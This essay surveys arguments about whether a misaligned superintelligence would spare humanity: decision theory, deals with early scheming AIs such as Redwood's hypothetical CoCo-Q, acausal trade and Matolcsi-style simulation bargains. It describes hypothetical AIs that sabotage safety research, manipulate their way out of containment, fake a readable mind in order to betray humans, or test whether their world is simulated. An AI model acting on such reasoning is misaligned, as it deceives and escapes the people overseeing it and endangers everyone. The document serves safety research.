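*Causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best effects. Nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box, so you should take both and gain an extra $1,000. But people who reason this way usually find the closed box empty. The average winnings are:

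Closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) recommends taking only the closed box. It treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. The predictor has a model of your procedure, so whatever you choose, her model has very probably produced the same choice. Similarly, two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7,336 if you add 6,288 and 1,048, though neither affects the other. *Logical decision theory* is the family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its procedure everywhere the procedure runs.

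The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma between you and a twin who thinks exactly as you do. If you both cooperate, you each get $1 million, and if you both defect, you each get $1,000. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever your twin does, you gain $1,000 by defecting, so two causal reasoners both defect and get $1,000 each. Two logical reasoners cooperate and get $1 million each, without a contract or any liking for each other.

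Results like this have led some people to hope that a paperclip maximizer would leave us a few stars. Soares argued in 2022 that they misunderstand the theory. A logical reasoner cooperates only when the other side's action depends on its own. If someone filled the closed box without predicting anything, the reasoner would take both boxes. If it played the prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, it would defect, because the rock will do the same thing either way.

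The dependence can be very weak, though. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking only the closed box is better when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

or when p is above 50.05%. She only has to be slightly better than a coin toss, because $1,000 is so little compared with $1 million. An AI would lose a far smaller fraction than that by sparing us.

The theory also has a gap, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Applying it requires working out what would happen if a procedure gave an output that, as a matter of logic, it doesn't give. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, so it is often unclear whose choices depend on whose.

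### A promise nobody can enforce

A problem based on an example of Parfit's is closer to our situation. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 when you get there. She can't make you pay, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. A causal reasoner would keep the money once it reached the city. The driver can tell, so she leaves it to die. A logical reasoner would pay, because the driver's decision to help depends on whether it would pay.

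Now suppose that people have an AI locked in a secure computer, and they offer to release it if it promises to leave us the Earth. With probability d, they can tell what it would do and will release it only if it would keep its promise. Otherwise they will release it whatever it would do. If it is an AI that keeps the promise, it ends up with 1 − c of everything, where c is the fraction it loses by sparing us. If it is an AI that breaks the promise, its expected share is 1 − d. It does better to keep the promise if

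d > c

For the AI to give up half the universe, people would need a better than even chance of being able to tell whether it would keep its word. A chance of one in 60 billion would be enough for it to accept a month's delay.

Soares thinks that in practice people's decision to release the AI would not depend on what it later does, because they can't see what a much more intelligent future version of it will decide. At best they can look at its code and guess that it has a 50% chance of handing over half the universe. They might then release it because an expected quarter sounds better than anything the next AI will give them. But they would have made the same guess about an AI that was going to betray them, so the AI gains nothing by actually handing over half. Soares also expects a superintelligence to manipulate its way out, or the company to release it because competitors are close behind.

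If people would release only an AI whose mind they could read, the AI would have a reason to make its mind readable. Soares replies that it would have an even stronger reason to *seem* readable. He imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its mind that humans don't understand, and cooperates only with agents who can find it. The AI could then trade with alien superintelligences, which could find the password, and still betray us.

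Greenblatt objected that Soares devotes much of his argument to whether an AI would give us half the universe, when the question was whether it would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on us. The size of the share matters a lot in the inequality. Soares did consider a single star system, which he put at about 10⁻²⁴ of the total. He thinks an AI could refuse us even that, because it could become sure enough that our decision hadn't depended on its own. This would take about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide, some of which it could get by scanning our brains and seeing which parts of its code we had failed to check. To refuse us a month's delay, it would need only about 36 coin tosses' worth.

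Soares is probably right that an AI could learn this much about the people who released it. The AI would find it harder to be equally sure that it had the right decision theory, since the theory's inventors say it is unfinished. But a remaining doubt of one in 60 billion wouldn't clearly favour us, because it could just as easily be a doubt about whether keeping the promise would lose the AI something.

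Soares also argues that anyone able to verify such a promise wouldn't need it, because they would understand minds well enough to build an AI with good goals. One commenter answered that checking an AI might be easier than designing one. But people who could check an AI could ask for much more than the Earth. Soares suggests that they could keep the AI switched off unless it wrote a second AI that they could verify would use 99.9% of the universe for human goals and the rest for paperclips.

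### Deals with AIs that are still weak

Recent proposals call for making deals with AIs before they are strong enough to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that, in March 2028, has an AI called CoCo-Q that secretly seeks power. CoCo-Q is too weak to take over, so it mostly does its work and occasionally sabotages safety research. Nine months later the company deploys a more capable AI, CoCo-R, which eventually takes over.

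The company could instead have paid CoCo-Q to reveal that it was misaligned, stop the sabotage and report the security flaws it knew about. The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represented CoCo-Q's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools to work out from stored records whether CoCo-Q had kept its side of the deal.

CoCo-Q might not trust the company to keep its promise. Suppose it values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 1% chance of taking over, which it would give up by accepting the offer. If it thinks the promise has a 50% chance of being kept, it should refuse any offer below 2% of the reachable universe, or 400 million galaxies. If it has less trust, the offer has to be larger, and Redwood Research warns that a very large offer is itself hard to believe. An AI that was easier to satisfy would accept much less.

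CoCo-Q doesn't need logical decision theory to find such a deal attractive. It has a reason to keep its side because humans will still be in control when they check what it did, and can refuse to pay. The alternative is to help CoCo-R and hope for a reward, which Redwood Research compares to betraying a besieged city to the army outside. CoCo-Q would then be in much the same position as the people in Soares's argument. If it couldn't tell whether CoCo-R would reward it, CoCo-R would have no reason to.

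*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) argues that some things are much easier to buy from an AI than others. An AI may be able to provide evidence of its misalignment in a single conversation, and people can often check that evidence immediately. They may need years to find out whether an AI's safety research was any good. A promise not to take over is even harder to buy, because nearly every copy of the AI would have to keep it for a long time, whenever the stakes were high. The post therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon.

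The AI may also doubt that the deal is real, because its developers can train false beliefs into it. Even if the deal is real, the law doesn't protect the AI's property. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* added that no AI company can guarantee what will happen in the long term, so long-term promises could make humans less credible.

These deals could make a takeover less likely, but they give CoCo-R no reason to leave us the Earth afterwards, since it never promised anything. Even CoCo-Q would lose its ordinary reason to keep a promise if it became so powerful that nobody could withhold its payment.

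### Cooperating with strangers

There is a case in which a logical reasoner would cooperate even with Soares's rock. Suppose one in ten of its opponents is a rock, and the other nine cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with a rock. With the payoffs from the twin's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates gets $1 million per game. An agent that defects against rocks finds that everyone else defects against it, so its average is

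0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An AI might spare a helpless species if enough other agents cared how it treated the helpless. Soares doubts that many do. He adds that the wealth of those who care matters more than their number, because together they would have to offer the AI more than it gained by betraying us. That would be very difficult if the AI gained half the universe. If it gained only a month, they would have to offer about 30 billion times less.

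Agents like this might exist somewhere, even if the AI never meets them. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld argues that agents in a sufficiently large universe have a reason to help one another's goals without any contact. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this research now calls the idea *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The argument usually relies on *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the act that would be the best news. Helping distant strangers is evidence that others who think like you are doing the same, and some of the strangers they help may share your goals.

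Oesterheld illustrates this with a game for 20 people who think alike and can't communicate. Each can either give every other player $2 or keep $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone gives, but only $5 if everyone keeps. A player whose choice is good evidence of what the others will choose should therefore give.

The evidence doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose two players can each keep an amount k or give the other an amount g. Giving is better if

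g × (P₁ − P₂) > k

where P₁ is the probability that the other player gives if you do, and P₂ is the probability that they give if you don't. If these are 80% and 20%, g has to be more than five-thirds of k.

The agents who help you can also be different from the ones you help. In another of Oesterheld's games, the players stand in a long line, and each can either give the next player $5 or keep $2. You can never repay the player before you. But if you don't know your position, there is probably someone before you, and your giving is evidence that they gave too. Oesterheld applies this to a civilization that discovers a much more primitive one and could easily destroy it for its resources. If the stronger civilization might be weak compared with others, it has a reason to leave the primitive one alone.

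This reason works poorly for a paperclip maximizer. In the line, a gift is worth $5 to the player who receives it and only $2 to the player who gives it up. But a planet the AI received would make no more paperclips than the one it gave up. If the AI left us a planet as evidence that someone stronger would leave it one, it would at best break even.

### How a few benefactors could be enough

The AI would do better if some distant civilizations cared much more about weak species than about the matter needed to keep them alive, because those civilizations could make paperclips for any AI that spared its creators.

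Suppose that one in a million powerful civilizations feels this way and spends a thousandth of its resources on such payments. Suppose also that nearly all the others are indifferent AIs that have to decide whether to spare their makers, and that everyone controls about the same amount. The payment available for each AI is then

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

of what it controls. This is sixty times what the AI loses by a month's delay. By Oesterheld's formula, the AI should spare us if doing so raises the probability of payment by more than one-sixtieth, or about 1.7 percentage points. A payment for half the universe would have to be at least 500 million times as large.

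None of this works unless the AI cares about paperclips in places it will never see. An AI that wanted only to keep its own reward signal high would gain nothing from those paperclips. Oesterheld's argument also requires that agents can work out one another's goals well enough to help.

### Why the benefactors might not pay

Soares points out that distant civilizations who want more flourishing people can create them at home, without first filling their own space with paperclips. This objection is strong if sparing us requires half a universe, and it still has some force if sparing us requires a month's delay. Like the buyers of scans, a benefactor would have to care about us in particular, or already have nearly everything it wanted at home.

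Soares allows that some aliens might be rich enough to make piles of paperclips in return for a few spared species. Greenblatt thought this came close to admitting that an AI might spend a tiny share of its resources on us. But Soares asks why the aliens would pay for us when they could pay for giant gold obelisks. He also says that people counting on alien charity would do better to hope for buyers who meet the AI and pay for our scans, which at least wouldn't require the aliens and the AI to predict each other across the universe.

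The benefactors would also have to guess what each AI wants. If the AIs valued only 1% of what the benefactors made, the value they received would fall to one part in 100 billion, which is less than an AI loses by a month's delay.

Another worry is that we have almost nothing to offer in return. In Oesterheld's scheme this doesn't matter, because the AI's reward comes from others. But he thinks cooperators can safely leave out anyone who doesn't cooperate in this way at all, which could exclude most humans. We would then depend on benefactors who cared about weak species whether or not those species cooperated for decision-theoretic reasons.

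The AI's choice may not tell it much about the benefactors' choice. They decide whether to make paperclips for strangers, while the AI decides whether to spare its makers, and they may reason very differently. Redwood Research thinks that an early AI's situation is too unlike that of a mature alien civilization for evidential cooperation between them. An AI that had already taken over would be more like such a civilization, but it might know that it had nobody to fear. When the players in Oesterheld's line know their positions, the first has no reason to give, since nobody is before them. The second can work this out and keeps the money too, and so on. Players can avoid this if they commit to giving before they learn their positions.

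A commenter on Soares's argument suggested that agents could also differ in how widely they see such connections. One agent might think its choice was linked to that of anyone who reasoned roughly as it did, while another might see a link only to near-perfect copies of itself. Logical decision theory is stricter than evidential decision theory about which connections count. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if two calculators both happen to be pink, painting one green wouldn't change the other. On their view, the benefactors' behaviour matters only if it comes from the same reasoning as the AI's, or from a prediction of that reasoning.

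An AI that used causal decision theory would ignore all of this, because it can't affect civilizations beyond its reach. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal reasoner would want to change how it reasons about *future* problems like Newcomb's, since that could affect what predictors expect of it. But it would go on reasoning causally about predictions already made. A distant civilization that had already decided what to do could therefore give it no reason to spare us.

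### Trading by proof

*Acausal trade* is an exchange between agents who can't communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. It seems to lead to an infinite regress, because each agent has to predict an agent that is predicting it. Critch argues that the agents can avoid the regress by proving things about each other instead of running simulations.

Let x mean "we both cooperate", and write □x for "there is a proof of x". Suppose both agents cooperate if they can prove that □x → x, in other words, that a proof of their cooperation would mean they do cooperate. Their rule is then

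□(□x → x) → x

A short result called Payor's lemma shows that they will cooperate:

1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well.
2. So if there is a proof of x, there is also a proof of □x → x.
3. By their rule, that second proof makes both agents cooperate. So □x → x.
4. The agents can follow steps 1 to 3 themselves, which gives them a proof of □x → x.
5. By their rule, they both cooperate.

Such a deal requires each agent to know the other's decision rule. Two superintelligences might manage that, but people who can't understand an AI's code can't make one with it.

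Critch thinks that trading with one civilization at a time would be inefficient anyway, and that a civilization would do better to ask what most others would value or permit, and act on that. He expects many of the resulting norms to be familiar, especially those about respecting boundaries, such as getting a civilization's consent before visiting its planet. An AI that followed this norm would leave us the Earth. But Critch strongly suspects that the norms are not compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically, and he says they don't solve the problem of AI safety.

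Armstrong found that the problems with acausal trade were mostly practical, although he had expected subtle theoretical ones. An agent can't observe its trading partners, so it has to guess which ones exist, what they want and what division they would consider fair. Its partners may also try to extort it.

Armstrong also describes a "double decrease". If an acausal network has fewer contributors, each of them gains less from it and so contributes less. If half the benefactors in the earlier example dropped out and the rest halved their contributions, the total would fall to a quarter, or fifteen times what an AI loses by a month's delay. After three such decreases, the total would be a sixty-fourth of the original, slightly less than the AI's loss. The effect also works in reverse, and Armstrong thinks there could be so many possible partners that a lot of trade happens despite the guesswork.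 But he notes that designers might deliberately build AIs that don't trade in this way, and such an AI would have no reason to accept the benefactors' offer.

A few people who commented on Soares's argument hoped that an AI would choose as if it didn't yet know its own goals. Since those goals might turn out to be human ones, it could favour a policy under which whoever wins leaves a little for everyone else. Another commenter doubted that an AI would ever adopt this way of choosing, because by the time it could decide how to reason, it would already know that it wanted paperclips and would expect fewer of them if it left anything for us.

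## Rewards from a civilization that might be simulating the AI

A distant civilization could test how an AI would treat its makers by running it in a simulation detailed enough for the AI to mistake for the real world. An AI that took over our world would then have to consider that it might be in such a simulation. In a *simulation bargain*, a future civilization promises to reward simulated AIs that spare humans, which gives an AI that can't tell whether its world is real a reason to spare them.

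### Nelson's coin toss

Rolf Nelson proposed this in 2007 on a blog whose posts include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). He suggested that people could influence a rogue AI they had no power over by convincing it that it might be living in a simulation controlled by a powerful friend of theirs, who would reward it for treating them well and punish it for treating them badly. Nelson admitted that neither he nor his readers would ever accept this reasoning, but he thought an AI might.

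His worked example has two AI builders, Alice and Bob. Alice would build a friendly AI, while Bob would mistakenly build one that cares only about its own reward. Nobody knows which of them is competent, so they toss a coin to decide who goes ahead. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will create a copy of Bob's AI, show it exactly what it would have seen if Bob had won, and shut it off unless it leaves people reasonably free.

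Bob's AI can't tell how the coin fell. If it takes everything, it gets 1 if Bob won and 0 if Alice won. If it leaves people free, it gets 0.999 either way. With p as the probability that Alice won, it does better to leave people free when

0.999 > 1 − p

or when p is above 0.001. A fair coin makes p about 500 times as large as it needs to be.

In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga had reached a similar conclusion about a human villain, Dr. Evil. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should back down if he might be a copy who faces torture, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not back down.

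Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* as a way of controlling an AI and called it *anthropic capture*. *Message to Any Future AI* builds on Nelson's version and addresses AIs directly, arguing that they are probably in a simulation that tests whether they are benevolent to humans.

### Matolcsi's offer

The most detailed version is David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Matolcsi assumes that some human civilization builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and then spreads through much of the reachable universe. He proposes that it spend a small part of its resources as follows:

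1. It simulates many societies that are about to build a powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI, one that is just smart enough to take over the world. If computers can't manage this, the civilization can let life evolve on real planets under a sky of fake stars.
2. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of the simulations, the civilization watches what it does.
3. To earn the reward, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
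4. It must do this before it is smart enough, or knows enough, to find out whether its world is real.
5. If it meets these conditions, the civilization gives it ten real planets to use almost as it likes. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, the civilization stops it and gives it, at best, a server to run on.

The order matters because the AI may later become almost certain that its world is real. For example, its probes might reach more galaxies than anybody would bother to simulate. By then it will already have changed its own code, so it will still leave us alone.

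Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward for each person it killed while taking over. He would still give it two planets if it left some people alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran their uploads. He would add ten planets if it improved the Earth in ways the inhabitants didn't object to. The AI only has to predict what would earn the reward, as it learned to do in training, rather than work out the best possible future for humanity.

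He wrote the post partly for AIs to read, and he hopes any AI that finds it will treat it as evidence that civilizations like ours make such offers.

### One planet against ten

Let p be the probability that the AI is in one of these simulations. If it spares us, it gains ten planets with probability p and loses one planet with probability 1 − p. It should spare us if

10p > 1 − p

or when p is above 1/11, about 9%. Matolcsi expects p to be much higher than that, because a successful civilization could run many simulations for every real planet like ours.

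Ten planets would be far too few if sparing us delayed the AI. Suppose it loses L if its world is real and gains G if its world is a simulation. It should spare us if

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (L + G)

A month's delay at Ord's rate loses about 25 billion stars, so the AI would have to be almost certain that it was in a simulation for ten planets to make up for the loss. Matolcsi saw this problem and estimated that a year's delay would lose at most one part in 100 million of the reachable universe, including galaxies that aliens might claim before the AI reached them. He thought that enough people would be willing to offer about one part in ten million.

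| Loss if the world is real | Payment if it is a simulation | Probability of simulation needed |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | Ten planets | 9% |
| A month's delay at Ord's rate | Ten planets | Over 99.9999999% |
| A month's delay at Ord's rate | One ten-millionth of the reachable universe | 0.017% |
| A year's delay at Matolcsi's upper limit | One ten-millionth of the reachable universe | 9% |

An AI with a limited goal would accept much worse odds. If it mainly wanted to survive, it would gain almost nothing from one more planet but lose everything if the simulators shut it off. Matolcsi hoped to ask such an AI for more than the Earth. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals and would protect the original AI. If it only spared people, he would give it a 50% chance of surviving, and if it refused to cooperate, at most 25%. Greenblatt objected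 that other civilizations could make competing offers to the same AI, so winning it over would take larger and larger offers until the deal was no longer a good one. Matolcsi agreed that this made the larger deal less likely.

### Paying the AI with its own resources

In 2022, Soares had argued against a different simulation scheme, in which humans ask an AI for half the universe. They promise to use their half to run many copies of the AI, and to give it 1% of the universe in return for its generosity. If the AI refuses, it keeps everything and nobody is left to run the copies. If it agrees, it ends up with

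0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51

The AI therefore compares 1 with 0.51 and refuses. More copies wouldn't help, because the humans can run them only if the AI has already agreed.

The reward has to come from resources that the AI couldn't have taken for itself. In Matolcsi's scheme, it comes from worlds where humans kept control and is larger than what the AI gives up.

The number of simulations matters less than it seems to. Suppose humans keep control in a fraction q of the worlds like ours. In each of those worlds they run n simulations and pay G in each one. An AI that chooses as if for every AI in its position should spare us if

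q × nG > (1 − q) × L

Here nG is the total reward. A million simulations that give ten planets each are worth as much to the AI as one simulation that gives ten million planets. Running more simulations makes the AI more likely to be in one, but if the total reward is fixed, each simulation gives proportionally less.

Soares and Greenblatt made this point in the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Matolcsi accepted it for an AI that reasons this way. He would run many simulations anyway, because the first AI to take over might reason differently, and running them would probably take few resources compared with the rewards.

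If humans keep control in one world out of ten, the total reward has to be more than nine times what the AI loses by sparing humanity. For a month's delay, that is a little over two galaxies out of the 20 billion.

### Seventy-five coin tosses

The bargain fails if q is too small, and Soares thinks it could be far smaller than our estimated odds of success suggest. Someone might give humanity a 20% chance of success because they don't know how hard it is to align an AI. If it turns out to be much too hard for us, nearly every world like ours fails, and almost no civilization is left to reward the AI.

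These worlds are usually branches of a quantum multiverse. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a random quantum event happens in some branch, and each branch has a weight that matches the probability of its result. Suppose we would have succeeded only if 75 events with even odds had all gone a particular way. The successful branches then have a weight of about

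(1/2)⁷⁵ ≈ 1 / (4 × 10²²)

Twenty billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each contain 2 × 10²¹ stars. If the survivors used all of them for the AI's goals, the AI's expected reward would be about a twentieth of a star. Even at the top of Ord's range, 10²³ stars, the expected reward would be less than three stars, far too little to make up for a month's delay.

Matolcsi answered that the relevant chance is that of a civilization roughly like ours succeeding, starting perhaps 200 years ago, rather than our own chance from here. The successful civilization only has to be similar enough that his making the offer here is evidence that someone there makes it too. He expects such offers to be common, since even people who go on to succeed will probably have been unsure beforehand and wanted to protect themselves against failure.

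Soares replied that relying on branches that split from ours earlier creates a different problem. People in a branch that split off recently would remember us and want to save us, but nearly all of them die when we do. A branch that split off long ago is more likely to survive, but its people have a vast number of lost civilizations to rescue, many of them closer to their own than ours is.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt also thought 75 coin tosses was a strange figure for someone who works on AI safety. A little quantum randomness around the time of Soares's conception, equivalent to one or two coin tosses, could have led to a different person being born. If his work reduces the chance of an AI takeover by only one in ten billion, then one or two coin tosses can change the odds by about that much, which is trillions of times more than the weight Soares was discussing. Greenblatt estimated that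 even an extra week of Soares's work, because he happened not to fall ill, would change the odds by about one in ten trillion.

This is a good argument against a weight as low as one in 4 × 10²², but it doesn't show that the weight is high enough for a deal. Greenblatt acknowledged that one in ten billion would be "rough from a trade perspective". The survivors would have to spend everything they had to make up for six months' delay.

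Soares said that 75 coin tosses was roughly the point at which survivors could no longer buy a single star, and that he had not meant it as an estimate. He thought people who could already hear the AI's factories approaching were in a far worse position than that. He thought 75 coin tosses starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough to save humanity, since they could change who was born. His best guess was that it would take more than 75 starting from today, if Earth is doomed, but he hadn't thought about it in detail.

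Nobody can measure q, the fraction of worlds that succeed, but it is fairly clear which values matter. If the survivors offer one ten-millionth of their universe, they can compensate the AI for a month's delay as long as at least one world in about 6,000 succeeds, which is roughly the chance of 12 coin tosses all landing heads. If only one in a trillion succeeds, even their entire universe would not be enough.

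### Insurance with other species

The survivors need not be human. Greenblatt imagined three inhabited planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. The inhabitants really don't want to die, so they agree that any planet that wins will spend up to a thousandth of its resources on saving the others. Without the deal, each species has a 50% chance of survival. With it, a species dies only if all three planets lose, so its chance rises to

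1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%

Soares compared this to letting someone with a grapefruit-sized throat tumour join a cancer insurance pool. A competent civilization could think a little harder, work out that it was safe, and decline to join. Greenblatt answered that people would want to join at age ten, before they knew who would smoke. In his view, a civilization that reasons well should keep to the deal it would have wanted before it knew how competent it was.

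Soares also worried that the failures would be correlated. If alignment is too hard for everyone in the pool, all three planets fail and the insurance saves none of them. Greenblatt thought that at least one in a thousand civilizations with prospects like ours would succeed even if the problem turned out to be hard, which should be enough to save the rest. Both came to think that kindness from other civilizations was more likely to save us than insurance.

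### Which AIs to pay

The survivors also have to reward the AI with something it wants. Soares pointed out that one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors wouldn't know which kind had killed us. If it takes 100 yes-or-no answers to describe an AI's goals, as one reader supposed, there would be about 10³⁰ possible AIs, far too many to simulate and reward.

Matolcsi replied that the survivors in each branch could choose an AI at random. If there are 1,000 equally common goals, only a thousandth of the rewards go towards paperclips, but paperclip maximizers also control only a thousandth of the lost worlds. Their gains and losses shrink by the same factor, so they should still accept.

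But this assumes that the survivors choose from the right set of AIs. Soares doubted that they could, and compared the task to guessing the positions of gas molecules in a box. If the gas started in one corner long ago, you can easily invent a plausible arrangement of the molecules now, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if you ran time backwards. In the same way, the survivors would invent plausible AIs that had never existed in any branch, and waste nearly all their rewards on them.

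Matolcsi answered with an example of two AIs, one real and one simulated. One wants paperclips and the other wants corkscrews, and their worlds differ in many other ways, but neither can tell which of them is real. The simulated AI will get ten planets if it gives up one. Both AIs should give up a planet, even though the simulators have never modelled the real one.

After a long argument, Matolcsi offered to bet on the question and let judges decide. While they were working out the terms, Soares called his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect" and accepted that an AI should take the deal if it couldn't tell the simulations from reality. The simulators could also find real examples by waiting until a species in their own part of the universe was about to lose control to an AI.

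Soares thought this made the simulation unnecessary, though. The simulators could introduce themselves to the AI, buy its makers for one star and give the makers another to live on, instead of hiding and giving the AI two stars for leaving its makers one. That is the same as selling us to aliens, which would only require the AI to keep scans of us. Matolcsi's offer could do more for people who want to keep their bodies, since its largest reward is for leaving them physically alive. He would also run artificial simulations, so that an AI with no aliens nearby would still have a reason to cooperate.

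Some AIs might want things that no decent civilization would give them. If an AI loved hunting foxes, Matolcsi would offer it 30 planets stocked with robot foxes instead of 10 with real ones. He admits that some goals might be too terrible for any compromise, and an AI that knew its goal was one of these would have no reason to spare us.

### Other people's simulations

An AI that believes it might be in a simulation has to guess what the simulators want. Soares asked why they would reward it for being nice to humans, when they could reward it for pursuing its own goals well or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of humans have the best reason to simulate this moment in history. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, they care about the Earth in particular, so he expects few others to offer the AI more for it.

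One commenter asked whether the same argument meant people should be nicer to crows, in case the descendants of crows rule some other branch. Matolcsi thought this case was much weaker because no crow 50 million years ago feared losing to the primates and wished for a promise that would protect it, whereas many people today have that fear about AI.

Lucius Bushnaq, an AI researcher, pointed out that an AI that had taken over could run simulations too, in which young AIs did as they liked. If humans win in one world out of a thousand and run a million simulations there, that averages 1,000 per world. If the AIs that win in the other worlds run only 100,000 each, the human simulations make up about 1% of the total, and a young AI will think it unlikely that it is in one of them.

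This works against an AI that only counts simulations. It works much less well against one that counts rewards, because an AI that simulates its younger self creates no extra paperclips. Bushnaq himself doubted that the contest would happen, since an AI with a good decision theory would ignore the number of simulations. He expected something like an ordinary negotiation to avoid a fight, with humans getting a share about as small as their chance of winning the fight. He didn't know if that share would preserve humanity for an hour, a year or a billion years. Greenblatt thought one part in 100 million of the resources should be enough.

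In *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggests that even simulations run for other reasons could help distant civilizations trade. He argues that a simulation of Earth made for entertainment or social science would also reveal who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade. Its owners could sell this information to neighbours who wanted to make acausal deals.

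One commenter replied that people produce useful information far more often than they sell it. Another argued that there are too many civilizations to simulate them all, so some would take the benefits of trade and give nothing back. Davidson answered that if each civilization simulated a million others, each would on average appear in a million simulations, and civilizations could reward only those they saw rewarding others. He wasn't sure they would coordinate on this. Even if they did, an AI would have a reason to spare us only if some of those civilizations wanted to reward it for doing so.

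### Whether the AI would believe it

Soares argued in 2022 that an AI could recognize the real world in several ways. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could run today. The AI could test for that power by factoring an enormous number, since the answer is hard to find but easy to check. It could also make brilliant trades on the stock market and see whether the world reacted as billions of real people would.

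A superintelligence could use these tests to catch a company that tried to fool it with a simulation on the company's own servers. The tests are much less useful against a civilization with billions of galaxies, which could do the factoring for the AI and has had plenty of time to study stock markets. Matolcsi adds that the simulators could interfere with the AI's sensors and even its thoughts, for example by making it underestimate how likely humans were to succeed, though he isn't sure this would be ethical. A real AI that calculated a very low chance of human success would then have to consider whether somebody had tampered with the calculation.

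Another commenter thought the AI could spare us at first, find out whether the deal was real once it was much smarter, and kill us if it wasn't. Greenblatt pointed out that this would reduce its loss only slightly, since most of the loss comes from the early delay. Under Matolcsi's rules, an AI that waits to find out also gets nothing.

An AI might also ignore the argument. Matolcsi observes that some people are very shrewd about politics and deception but would never give up anything real for the sake of hypothetical simulators. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson wrote that humans never change their behaviour in response to simulation arguments, and that other intelligences might ignore such arguments for the same reasons.

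Even an AI that accepted the offer might kill huge numbers of people while taking over, because the planets it would forfeit are worth far less to it than a better chance of winning the universe. Matolcsi thinks that the AI would probably not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but that his offer would not stop it from bombing the United States if that helped it win.

### Offers and threats

Nelson's plan includes punishment as well as reward, which may make it useless. Soares defines a threat as a commitment to make someone worse off unless they do what you want, even though carrying it out would also leave you somewhat worse off. He argues that an agent with a logical decision theory ignores threats, because giving in would encourage more of them. Nelson's 2012 list also includes an AI that sees the plan as coercion and either ignores it or retaliates.

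One way to tell an offer from a threat is to ask whether the AI would prefer that the simulators had never existed. Bob's AI would, since it cares only about its own reward and Alice's simulation exists to cut off that reward if the AI misbehaves. A paperclip maximizer would not prefer that Matolcsi had never existed, because he would destroy none of its paperclips and it would get ten planets on which to make more if it cooperated. Even if an AI refused his offer, he would usually give it a server to live on, because he wants every mind in the simulations to be glad that it was created.

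Soares thinks the plan could still amount to a threat against an AI that cares about the total of its own experiences across all its copies. Simulated copies with poor experiences would lower that total, so the AI might prefer that nobody had made them. The plan is therefore easier to defend as a bargain when the AI cares about the world outside itself, provided that the simulators deliver the reward.

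### Whether the winners would pay

People who had survived would have less reason to reward the AI than people who are still afraid. Matolcsi expects that after a million safe years he might see no point in giving up ten good planets, so he wants to commit himself now. Wei Dai doubted that anyone today can bind their future self. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that the adult might well keep the vow if it required only one part in 100 million of the money. Wei Dai answered that this fraction would matter more to future utilitarians, who would value resources in proportion to their amount.

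Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought people should promise only to consider the idea carefully later, because acausal trade could turn out to be dangerous. Matolcsi largely accepted this. He now promises to support the plan and spend a significant part of his own resources on it, unless someone discovers a serious problem with it.

The AI doesn't need to be sure that people will keep such promises. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will, the promised reward only has to double. It also doesn't need everyone to contribute. If the survivors divided the universe equally among eight billion people, 800 of them would together own the ten-millionth that Matolcsi wants to offer.

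A strict total utilitarian would not be one of the 800, because a trade of planets can't benefit both sides if each values every planet equally. Suppose humans in the worlds where they survive offer an AI ten planets if it leaves humans one planet in the worlds it wins. If humans survive in more than one world in eleven, the AI gains planets on average, and humans and their descendants lose them. If they survive in fewer, the trade is good for the utilitarian, but the AI refuses it because it would lose planets on average. The deal works only because most people care far more about saving everyone on Earth than about ten more planets when they already have billions of galaxies.

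Even people who care about us might prefer another way to help. Habryka suggested that survivors could recreate the Earth in their own universe, which he thought would be a lot easier than rewarding an AI in another branch for sparing the original. Another commenter would simulate many possible worlds, find people who were about to be killed, and move them out of the simulation into the real world. Either plan might give people very much like us a good life, but an AI in our world would get nothing for leaving us the Earth.
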